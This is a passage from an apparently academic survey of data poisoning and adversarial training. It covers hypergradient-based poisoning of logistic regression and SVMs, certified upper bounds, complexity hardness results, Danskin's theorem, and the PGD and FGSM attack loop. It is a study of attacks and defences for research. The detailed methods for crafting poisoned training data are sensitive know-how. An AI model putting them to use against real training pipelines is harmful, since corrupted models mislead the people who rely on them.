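Xu and colleagues use the equivalence to give a new proof that SVMs are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. They conclude that robustness is the reason regularised SVMs generalise well. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from an equivalence, because the proof gives one sufficient explanation without ruling out others.

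### The hypergradient of a convex learner

In poisoning, the learner's best response rarely has a formula, but an attacker who wants to improve P step by step only needs to know how that response changes. This follows from the learner's first-order condition. At the optimum θ*(P), the gradient of the training loss L(θ; D ∪ P) with respect to θ is zero. That is true for every P, so when P changes slightly, θ* must move by just enough to keep the gradient at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this into an equation:

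H · (dθ*/dP) + C = 0, so dθ*/dP = −H⁻¹C

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to θ, and it measures how sharply the loss curves around the optimum. C is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, and it measures how much the gradient shifts when the poison changes. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient, which Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, use in this form:

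dV/dP = −Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇V

Here ∇V is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to θ, and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped.

In the mean-estimation example with one poisoned value p, the derivative of the training loss is 2θ − 0.2p. So H = 2, C = −0.2 and dθ/dp = 0.2/2 = 0.1, which agrees with the known solution θ = p/10. At p = 10, the validation loss θ² has a gradient of 2 with respect to θ, so the hypergradient is 0.1 · 2 = 0.2. At p = 0 the hypergradient is zero, so an attacker who starts there and follows it never moves, even though moving p in either direction would increase the validation loss.

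The formula requires H to be invertible, which at a minimum of the training loss means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The loss in the earlier example doesn't, because it depends only on the sum of two weights. Adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights fixes this. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) proves that the logistic loss with this penalty is strongly convex.

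Inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a faster method, which solves the linear system Hv = ∇V for v and then computes −Cᵀv. An iterative solver can do this using only products of H with vectors, so it doesn't need to store H. The attacker then moves the poison a small step along the hypergradient, projects it back into the permitted range, retrains the model and repeats. The attacker's problem is generally not convex even if the learner's is, so this procedure may end at a local optimum.

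### Attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) applied this idea to SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, so the Hessian formula doesn't apply directly. They instead differentiated the SVM's Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained problem. These conditions sort the training examples into three groups. Examples with margins above 1 don't affect the boundary, those with margins below 1 have a fixed maximum weight, and those with margins of exactly 1 have whatever weight balances the rest. If every example stays in its group when the poisoned point moves slightly, the solution is differentiable with respect to that point. The attack uses the derivative to move the point towards higher validation loss. The experiments included distinguishing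 pairs of MNIST digits, such as 4 and 0.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave the attacker a different goal, which is to find the smallest change to the training set that makes the learner arrive at a chosen target model. They replaced the learner's problem with its KKT conditions and covered SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. According to Costa and colleagues, the logistic regression experiment used only Spambase, a set of emails labelled as spam or not. Mei and Zhu made up target weights and found poisoned data that produced weights close to them. This shows that the optimisation works, but it does not measure how much damage an attacker could do to a spam filter.

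Costa and colleagues measured the damage on eight datasets. Their attacker adds points with fixed labels, half in each class, and chooses only the features, each scaled between 0 and 1. The learner uses logistic regression with λ = 1. They ran a local solver from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data. The table gives the average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points.

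| Dataset | Task | κ = 5% | κ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Spam filtering | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| College | University classification | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Banknote | Counterfeit detection | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| OJ | Brand choice | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Ionosphere | Radar | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| fgl | Glass identification | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy | Breast cancer diagnosis | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Smarket | Stock market direction | 1.2 | 0.3 |

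The stock market model's accuracy could not fall much, since it was only 51.2% on clean data. On Spambase, accuracy stopped falling after 5% poison, but the total logistic loss on the clean training data, which the attacker was maximizing, kept rising, from about 908 to 998. The attack may use combinations of features that no real email or tissue sample has, so these figures may overstate what a practical attacker could achieve.

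### Bounding the damage from above

An attack found by local search shows that a certain amount of damage is possible, but a better attack might do more. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a min-max problem to derive an upper bound and a candidate attack together. Their learner first removes outliers. Let F be the set of points that would pass its filter, so that any poison that reaches the training stage lies in F. The bound then takes three steps:

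1. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the clean examples is at most the total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together.
2. The learner has minimised this combined loss, so replacing θ*(P) with any other θ can't lower it.
3. For a fixed θ, each poisoned point contributes only its own loss, which is at most the largest loss of any point in F.

Dividing by the number of clean examples gives an inequality that holds for every θ:

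L(θ*(P); D) ≤ L(θ; D) + κ · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on P, so the same bound holds for every attack. This follows from weak duality, and the θ that minimizes the right-hand side gives the best bound. If the loss is convex in θ, so is the right-hand side, and gradient descent can find its minimum.

Each gradient step requires the worst point in F for the current θ. Collecting these points, one per step up to the permitted number, produces a candidate attack. Training on the clean data plus these points measures the attack's damage, and the true worst case lies between that damage and the bound.

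The two figures can be far apart. In the earlier example, with eight clean zeros and two poisoned values between −10 and 10, the bound on the average clean loss at θ = 0 is (2/8) · 100 = 25. If the first worst point is 10, the gradient step increases θ and the next worst point is −10. This candidate attack is harmless because it leaves the estimate at 0. The most damaging pair, (10, 10), gives a clean loss of 4. A filter that only accepts values between −2 and 2 would lower the bound to 1 and the true worst-case loss to 0.16.

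The analysis also assumes that the filter keeps all clean examples, because the combined loss would otherwise exclude the removed ones and the first step would fail. Costa and colleagues point out that this is an approximation, and that extending the bound to test loss requires the training and test losses to be close. The set F must not depend on the poison either. A filter that measures distance from an average computed on the contaminated data would violate this condition, because the attacker could move the average.

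Logistic regression has a bound that needs no filter. A model whose weights are all zero gives every example a probability of one half and a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whatever the example's features. The inequality then limits the average clean loss to (1 + κ) · 0.693, or 0.728 with 5% poison.

Costa and colleagues use a slightly sharper version of this bound as the starting point in a search for the best possible attack. They replace the learner's problem with the condition that its gradient is zero, which is exact because only the unique minimum satisfies it. The resulting equations contain the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that converts a score t into a probability. To remove it, they give each example an extra variable a and use a standard inequality:

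log(1 + eᵗ) + a·log a + (1 − a)·log(1 − a) − a·t ≥ 0

Equality holds only if a is the sigmoid of t. Requiring the sum of these expressions over all examples to be at most zero therefore forces every a to equal the sigmoid of its t. Combined with the gradient condition, this requirement becomes a single convex constraint. The only non-convex parts left are products of two variables, which arise because the poison's features multiply the model's weights.

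The solver SCIP divides the range of the variables into smaller and smaller pieces and bounds the loss an attack can cause in each, but none of its 128 runs proved an attack optimal within the one-hour limit. The reformulation still improved on the simple bound in all 32 combinations of dataset and poison fraction, while the direct formulation never did. On Spambase with 5% poison, the best attack reached a total loss of 913, and the solver proved that no attack could exceed 967. On Biopsy with the same poison fraction, the best attack reached 45.6 and the proven limit was 73.8, a gap of 62%.

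### Poisoning without solving the bilevel problem

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether an attacker needs to solve the bilevel problem to poison a linear model. Their heuristic places poisoned points where examples of one class are densest and gives them the label of another class. The classes then overlap, and a linear boundary can't bend around the mislabelled points. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but not the training set, and does not have to retrain the model. Each poisoned image is a weighted combination of a few real ones, so the attacker chooses about 15 weights for an MNIST image instead of 784 pixel values.

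They compared this heuristic with Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's attack on SVMs and a similar gradient-based attack on logistic regression. Each task was to distinguish two classes, either of MNIST digits, with 400 training images, or of CIFAR-10 photographs, with 300. At the largest budget, poison made up 20% of the final training set, so κ was 0.25. The heuristic lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the model was weakly regularised. It was also much faster. For logistic regression on frogs and ships, it took 9 seconds, while the bilevel attack took about 4.7 hours.

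The slower attacks that Cinà and colleagues describe as solving the bilevel problem exactly can't be finding its global optimum if a heuristic beats them on the same objective. These gradient attacks can stop at local optima, and they maximise a validation loss, whereas the comparison measures test accuracy. The experiments therefore show that the heuristic is a good substitute for those attacks, but they don't show that it comes close to the true worst case.

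### Regularisation against poisoning

The hypergradient formula suggests why a penalty on the weights limits damage. The penalty increases H, which makes θ* less sensitive to the poison. In the example with one poisoned value, adding θ² to the training loss raises H from 2 to 4 and halves dθ/dp to 0.05. A poisoned value of 10 then causes a validation loss of 0.25 instead of 1. However, if there were no poison and the clean values were all 4, the same learner would estimate 2 instead of 4.

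Xiao and colleagues (2015) found in experiments that regularised linear models were highly vulnerable, but they kept λ fixed during the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this result is too pessimistic, because a learner that tunes λ would choose a different value once the data were poisoned. In their formulation, the model trains on the poisoned data, the learner chooses λ to minimise the loss on a trusted validation set, and the attacker chooses P to maximise the same loss.

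The experiments used logistic regression on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and ImageNet (photographs), with 512 training examples and up to 85 poisoned points. Test error rose sharply when λ was very small, or was tuned on clean data and then fixed. A very large λ kept the error almost constant under attack but made the model worse when there was no attack. When λ was retuned as the amount of poison increased, its value grew, the error rose only moderately, and the model lost no accuracy on clean data. A neural network with two hidden layers followed the same pattern. With a weak penalty, its test error reached 12% at κ = 16.6%, while with tuned penalties the error levelled off once the poison reached about 10%.

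This defence depends on a validation set of 171 examples that the attacker could not change. A learner with no trusted data would have to tune λ on data that might be poisoned. The attacks were also local solutions, so a stronger attack could do more damage.

### Poisoned regression with an exact penalty

Some penalties also create kinks. The elastic net, a form of linear regression, penalises both the absolute values of the weights and their squares, and the absolute values have a kink at zero. Solla and Royset (2026) handle this in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* by smoothing the learner's problem and adding a small quadratic term, which makes the best response unique. They compute hypergradients of the smoothed problem at several nearby points, use them to choose a step, and gradually reduce the smoothing.

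The attacker also has a budget, which Solla and Royset enforce with an exact penalty. The algorithm multiplies the amount by which the attack exceeds its budget by a weight and adds the result to the objective. The penalty is exact if some finite weight makes a local solution of the original problem a local solution of the penalised one. They prove that one weight works for the original problem and for all sufficiently accurate smoothed versions, provided that their solutions converge to a local solution where the learner's best response is stable and the budget constraint is well behaved. In the poisoning experiment, they checked the stability condition only empirically and found that it usually held.

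The attacker in that experiment changes the target values of the training examples, not their features, and may change all of them within a total budget. On synthetic data with 100 training examples and 50 features, the attack raised the average validation error from 8.48 to 17.0 in about 3 seconds. A random search over 2,000 permitted attacks raised it to only 11.3 and took 26 seconds. The budget limits the squared length of the perturbation, which is about 1–5% of the squared length of the target vector, so the perturbation is roughly 10–22% as long as that vector. Solla and Royset understate this when they call the perturbation small, at 3% of the magnitude of the target values. The results are averages over only five synthetic datasets, and the convergence theorem guarantees a stationary point, not necessarily the worst attack.

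### Which steps fail for neural networks

The formula for the worst perturbation relies on each measurement having one fixed weight. In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels and can change sign within the budget. Replacing the weights with the gradient at x gives an estimate of the worst loss that may be too high or too low. The outer problem is also no longer convex.

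The exact hypergradient formula is hard to apply to neural networks because a zero gradient no longer identifies the learner's response. A network can have many points with zero gradient, and training may stop before it reaches any of them. The Hessian H is often singular, since different parameters can produce the same outputs. It is also very large, with about 71 billion entries for the small network of 266,433 parameters in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiment. They estimated the hypergradient from a limited number of training steps instead of using the exact formula.

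Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's bound fails on neural networks for other reasons. Its second step requires the trained model's combined loss to be no higher than that of the comparison model θ, which training a network doesn't guarantee. The third step requires finding the largest loss of any point in F. For a network, a search may miss this maximum, which would make the computed bound too low. Even a correct bound on the clean training loss might be of little use for a network that can memorise its training set.

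## Proofs of hardness and counterexamples

For neural networks, no formula gives the worst perturbation or the learner's response to poison, and hardness proofs give reason to doubt that a fast general method exists. A fast method here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A hardness proof shows that a fast method for every problem in some class would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades of trying.

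### Verifying a network's robustness

Certifying a network at one input requires determining whether any perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive, and 0 otherwise. The properties are linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and they include robustness under the maximum norm.

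NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. When the question is whether some perturbation changes a network's prediction on an input, the evidence is the perturbation itself, and checking it takes one run of the network. A successful attack therefore proves that the network is not robust at that input. No comparably short evidence for a "no" is known in general, and even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that the network is robust there.

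If we knew which ReLU units were active, the network would be linear and a standard linear solver could find the worst perturbation. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains how the Reluplex algorithm avoids trying most of them. It first solves the linear part without the ReLU constraints, then uses the resulting bounds to show that many units must be active or must be inactive. It splits the problem into cases only for the remaining units. The researchers used it to verify properties of 45 networks from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units. These networks are tiny compared with image classifiers, but the results show that some instances of an NP-complete problem can be solved at sizes of practical interest.

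### Local solutions of min-max problems

A learner might settle for a point where neither player can gain much by a small change, rather than the exact worst case. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied this weaker goal in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), for smooth functions that need not be convex in the minimiser's choice or concave in the maximiser's. If the permitted changes are small enough relative to the ignored gain, every point qualifies. They identified a less trivial range of change sizes in which solutions still always exist, and proved that finding one is PPAD-complete.

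PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for the same reason that a path with a beginning must have an end. The path runs through a huge collection of nodes joined by one-way links, with at most one link into each node and at most one out. Following the links from a node with no link into it must eventually lead to a dead end, but may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium is the best-known problem of this type.

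The proof from 2020 needed a constraint that forces the two players' choices to stay close. Adversarial training has no such constraint, so the result did not strictly apply to it. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if the two players face different constraints of this kind, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the function is linear in each player's choice.

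In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when each player chooses a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and neither player's choice restricts the other's options. Maximum-norm budgets and parameters confined to intervals both fit this form after rescaling. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find approximate solutions for all such functions in time polynomial in 1/τ, where τ is the permitted error.

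Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria made one player imitate the other. This technique does not carry over directly to zero-sum games, because the players' losses are opposite and the imitated player wants to move away from the imitator. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof instead builds two PPAD-hard problems into one function, so that any local solution gives a solution to at least one of them.

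Finding a point where the gradient is nearly zero is much easier when minimising a single non-convex function than in a min-max problem. Each sufficiently small gradient step lowers the function's value, which can't fall forever. Gradient descent ascent has no such measure of progress. For example, if u minimises and v maximises F(u, v) = uv, and both take simultaneous gradient steps with step size 0.1, each round multiplies the squared distance from the solution (0, 0) by 1.01, so the players spiral outwards. Other methods solve this example easily, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni point out that many algorithms are provably fast when the function is concave in the maximiser's choice, even if it is not convex in the minimiser's. For adversarial training, this makes the attacker's non-concave search a more serious theoretical obstacle than the learner's non-convex one.

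### Bilevel problems

Checking a proposed solution to a general bilevel problem can be hard, because it requires confirming that the follower's response is optimal. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether there is a choice such that, for every possible reply, some quickly checkable condition holds. In the bilevel case, the problem is to decide whether there is a pair (u, v) that gives the leader the value it wants, such that no reply v′ is better for the follower than v. Σ₂ᵖ includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger.

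The table lists how difficult it is to decide whether the leader can reach a given value. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to it.

| Bilevel problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Linear | NP-hard, even if the leader controls a single variable |
| Linear, with variables limited to 0 and 1 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Linear, with whole-number variables | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with a fixed number of leader variables |
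| Polynomial, with each follower variable in an interval | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) credits Jeroslow with the first proof that linear bilevel problems are NP-hard, and adds results for the single-variable case and the pessimistic version. Jeroslow also proved the result for variables limited to 0 and 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) gives the result for integer variables, and *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) gives the one for polynomial problems.

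Bolte and colleagues also show that the leader's objective, as a function of u alone, can jump even if F and G are smooth. They prove that smooth bilevel problems can reproduce essentially any function with jumps, provided that it takes the lower value at each jump and has a closed domain.

A small poisoning problem shows how the validation loss can jump. Suppose the training loss is (θ² − 1)² + pθ, where the attacker chooses p between −0.1 and 0.1, and the validation loss is (θ − 1)². The training loss has local minima near θ = 1 and θ = −1. The one near 1 is lower when p is negative and the one near −1 is lower when p is positive, so the validation loss at the lower minimum jumps from almost 0 to about 4 as p crosses zero. An attacker at p = −0.01 could cause this jump by raising p above zero, but the hypergradient there is about −0.0003, so gradient ascent would lower p instead.

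If the follower's problem is strongly convex, the best response changes smoothly and these jumps disappear. Many bilevel algorithms for machine learning assume strong convexity. Ordinary convexity helps much less. Bolte and colleagues show that it rules out few of the pathological functions. Even with strong convexity, the leader's problem can still be hard, as Costa and colleagues found when they searched for the best attack on penalised logistic regression.

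### Which model the poisoner gets

With the two-valley loss, the attacker also can't assume that a real learner will find the deeper valley. Gradient descent from θ = 0.5 ends near θ = 1 for every permitted p, so the attack has almost no effect. From θ = −0.5 it ends near θ = −1, and the validation loss is about 4 regardless of p. Neural networks also have ties between equally good θ, so the attacker's objective is ambiguous until the training procedure is specified.

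An attacker that improves the poison P over many rounds can retrain the model from a cold start, which resets the parameters before each round, or from a warm start, which continues from where the last round ended. Warm starts save computation but let earlier versions of P influence the result.

Suppose a model has two weights and fits the clean training data whenever they sum to 0, and its squared validation error is the square of the first weight. The attacker adds one poisoned point, which the model fits only if the first weight is 4. Training ends at (4, −4), where the squared validation error is 16. The attacker then changes the poisoned point into a copy of a clean one. With a warm start, the weights stay at (4, −4) because they already fit all the data, so the now harmless point appears to cause a squared error of 16. Training from a cold start at (0, 0) gives an error of 0.

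A victim who trains a new model from scratch is closer to the cold-start case. An attacker who optimises with warm starts may therefore overestimate the damage to this victim, and has to retrain from several fresh starting points to measure it. A victim who keeps updating one model on a changing dataset is closer to the warm-start case, so a poisoned point could still affect the model after it is removed from the dataset.

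### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

In adversarial training, the learner needs a direction in which to change θ that lowers the worst-case loss. Let M(θ) be the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on one example. The worst perturbation changes with θ, so finding the slope of M looks as difficult as finding a hypergradient. A theorem that Danskin published in 1966 avoids this:

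slope of M along d = max over worst perturbations δ* of d · ∇ℓ(θ; x + δ*, y)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed. If there is only one worst perturbation, the gradient of M is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The learner can find δ*, treat it as part of the data and take an ordinary training step. This works because the learner minimizes the same function that the adversary maximizes, so a poisoner whose objective differs from the learner's can't use the same shortcut.

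Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that, even when several perturbations are equally bad, a step against the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations lowers the worst-case loss M, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

The loss g(θ, δ) = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, with δ between −1 and 1, shows that a step against the gradient at a maximising δ can raise the worst-case loss, which here is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ = (0, 0), every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a maximiser. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is (1, 2), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss at δ = 1 falls to −0.5, but the attacker can switch to δ = −1, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.3. In general, a step of any size t > 0 in this direction raises the worst-case loss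 by 3t. A step of size 0.1 from the origin against (1, 0), the gradient at δ = 0, lowers the worst-case loss to −0.1.

The maximum in Danskin's formula covers all the worst perturbations, so a direction is safe only if it lowers the loss at all of them. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for such a direction using several perturbations. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the learner runs the PGD attack from several starting points and computes the gradient at each result. The learner then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, rescales it to length 1 and steps against it. In the example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their shortest weighted average is (1, 0).

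Exact ties may be rare in training, but near-ties cause the same problem when steps are large. At θ = (0, 0.01), δ = 1 is the only worst-case perturbation, so its gradient is the true gradient of M. A step of 0.1 still raises the worst-case loss from 0.02 to 0.28 because it takes θ₂ past zero. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, reports that PGD searches from different starting points reach perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses. This is consistent with near-ties being common, although the searches may all have missed the true maximum.

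In Latorre and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch of examples). They concede that PGD training still does better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, who co-wrote the DDi paper, adds in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023) that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The counterexample refutes the corollary as a general claim, but it doesn't show how often training steps go wrong.

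DDi also had problems on text. Raina and colleagues, who again include Cevher, trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Under a word-replacement attack, accuracy was 20.4% after ordinary training and 61.1% after DDi. Most of that gain came from rescaling the gradient to length 1, which made the model almost 100% confident in every prediction, so the attack couldn't detect which word changes were helping. When Raina and colleagues calibrated the model's confidence before attacking, DDi's accuracy fell to 23.1%. A version of DDi with seven search steps instead of three still reached 31.2% after calibration, so the method may have some real benefit.

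Danskin's theorem also requires the search to find at least one true maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a wrong maximiser can give a zero gradient and stop training. For example, let the loss be δ²θ with δ between −1 and 1, and let θ = 1. A gradient search that starts at δ = 0 stays there because the slope is 0. The gradient with respect to θ is also 0 there, so training stops even though the worst-case loss is 1. Starting the search at a random δ avoids this particular failure.

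### Alternating best responses

Taking turns may not lead to a solution, even if the attacker and the learner each solve their own problem perfectly. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a linear classifier whose data contain robust and non-robust features. The attacker chooses the best perturbation of each point for the current model, and the learner then chooses the best model for the perturbed data. This process may never converge, although the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

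A two-feature example shows the cycle. Suppose an input with label y = ±1 has a robust feature equal to y and a non-robust feature equal to 0.1y. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, and the learner's weights must lie between −1 and 1. The learner always gives the robust feature a weight of 1, since the attacker can reduce it no further than 0.8y. If the learner also gives the non-robust feature a weight of 1, the attacker changes that feature to −0.1y. Its sign is now opposite to the label's, so the learner switches its weight to −1. The attacker then changes the feature to 0.3y, the learner switches the weight back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

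The worst-case margin is 0.7 when the second weight is 1, and 0.5 when it is −1. A learner that ignored the non-robust feature would have a margin of 0.8. At the equilibrium, the learner ignores this feature and the attacker sets it to 0, so using it again would not increase the margin.

The cycle depends on the learner fully retraining against each attack. If the learner instead took small gradient steps and the attacker responded after each one, the second weight in this example would hover near 0, and shrinking the steps would make the weight converge. Practical adversarial training is closer to this second procedure, but Balcan and colleagues also report non-convergence in their adversarial training experiments.

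### Surrogate losses and robust error

The learner wants few errors under attack but minimises cross-entropy as a surrogate. When the model misclassifies an example, it assigns the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least log 2. The share of examples that an attacker can get misclassified is therefore at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by log 2. This bound is useful to the learner because reducing the surrogate loss lowers the maximum possible error.

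Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on classification error, but maximising it does not guarantee that an attacker causes an error. An example from Cevher has four classes, the first of which is correct. One perturbation gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, so the model misclassifies the input with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Another gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the model classifies it correctly with a cross-entropy of 1.35. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the second perturbation and fails. This can't happen with two classes, because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy gives the correct class its lowest probability, and so causes an error if any perturbation can. With more classes, an attacker can instead maximise the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey,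 Latorre and colleagues, 2023) builds this separate objective into training.

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average to the lowest possible value does the same to the error. If some sequence of models brings the worst-case cross-entropy to zero, the robust error also goes to zero, because the cross-entropy bounds it from above up to a constant factor. Consistency therefore holds in this case, provided that the learner finds the true worst perturbations.

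Consistency can fail if the labels are noisy. Suppose every input is x = 0 and its two labels are equally likely. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of one half, the lowest possible. If a classifier's score instead oscillates between 0.01 and −0.01 within the attacker's budget, the attacker can find a nearby input where the score has the wrong sign for either label, so the robust error is 1. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693, and smaller oscillations bring it arbitrarily close to that minimum. The same argument works for any convex loss of the margin, because no score does better on average than 0 when the labels are evenly split. Restricting the learner to smoother functions, such as linear ones, can rule out these oscillations.

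### Convergence theorems

Some theorems guarantee that adversarial training works, but their assumptions exclude the difficult cases. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget approaches the max-margin classifier, with an error in direction of roughly 1/√T after T steps. This is much faster than the logarithmic rate in Salehi and Hassibi's theorem.

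The early theorems cover very wide neural networks, in which each parameter barely moves during training, so the output is almost linear in θ. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) summarises two of them. The 2019 theorem by Gao and colleagues (not the team that proved the Stackelberg results) requires smooth activations and a width exponential in the number of input measurements. The 2020 theorem by Zhang and colleagues covers ReLU networks of polynomial width. Both guarantee a low training loss against the attack used in training. According to Mianjy and Arora, both also assume that the learner can obtain optimal attacks, which removes the part of the problem that makes verification hard.

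Mianjy and Arora also analyse the attacker's search. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker maximises log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the margin. This loss, divided by log 2, lies above the classification error. They instead use the reflected loss, −log(1 + eᶻ), which lies below the error and gives the attacker a steeper slope to follow on examples that the model classifies confidently. At a margin of 5, the slope is −0.993 for the reflected loss and about −0.007 for the ordinary one.

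Mianjy and Arora's theorem covers two-layer networks of any width with any bounded starting weights. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a slope α instead of replacing them with 0, and training updates only the hidden layer. The data must be linearly separable with a margin γ greater than the Euclidean budget ε. The number of training steps grows in proportion to 1/(γ − ε)², so raising the budget from half the margin to nine tenths of it multiplies this factor by 25. They acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

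A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only attacks that make the network wrong by a minimum amount. Let m be the number of hidden units and c the size of each output weight, with the hidden weights scaled to a total length of 1. The minimum is then 2(1 − α)εc√m, but a perturbation of size ε can change the output by at most εc√m. If α is below one half, no perturbation can turn a correct prediction into a large enough mistake, so the theorem limits only the error on clean inputs. The guarantee covers every successful attack when α = 1, but the network is then linear.

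In the experiments, reflecting the loss had no significant effect on the trained models' test performance. It is useful because it makes the attacker's search easier to analyse.

### Worst-case proofs and typical training runs

A hardness proof rules out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every problem in a class, but it doesn't establish how many of those problems are hard or whether ordinary data produce hard ones. The functions in Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof encode logical circuits, and no one has shown that training on photographs produces similar functions. We therefore can't use these proofs to predict whether a particular training run will fail. But they imply that any general guarantee of success must use some special property of the network or the data, as the convergence theorems do.

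The worst case also matters more in security than in ordinary training, because an attacker looks for inputs on which a model does badly. Yet hardness gives the learner little protection, because a poisoner doesn't need the best possible P, as Cinà and colleagues' heuristic for linear models showed. Hardness is a greater obstacle for a defender who wants to prove that no attack can do more than a given amount of damage, since that requires a bound on the true maximum.

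## Experiments on adversarial training

The hardness proofs don't show how often ordinary training on images encounters the hard cases. Mądry and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a training loop that most later methods modify.

### The PGD training loop and its one-step approximation

For each batch of training examples, the learner does the following:

1. It starts each example's perturbation δ at a random point within the budget ε.
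2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. It adds a small step α to δ at every pixel where the gradient is positive, and subtracts α where the gradient is negative.
4. It moves any pixel change larger than ε back to the limit.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. It holds the perturbations fixed and changes θ by an ordinary gradient step that lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs.

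Steps 1 to 5 are the PGD attack. Step 6 relies on Danskin's theorem, although ReLU networks and approximate searches don't meet the theorem's conditions. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps, so each update of θ needs eight gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one. The step size was 2 and the budget was 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Later papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 8/255. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

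The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a cheap approximation that replaces the search with a single step of size ε from the clean input:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

For a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM step is exactly the worst perturbation under the maximum norm. If the loss is curved, the single step can overshoot. Suppose an input has one pixel, the budget is 0.3 and the loss is 1 − 20(δ − 0.1)². At δ = 0 the loss is 0.8 and its slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 0.3, where the loss is only 0.2. Two PGD steps of 0.05 from δ = 0 reach the maximum of 1 at δ = 0.1.

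### How Mądry and colleagues tested the inner problem

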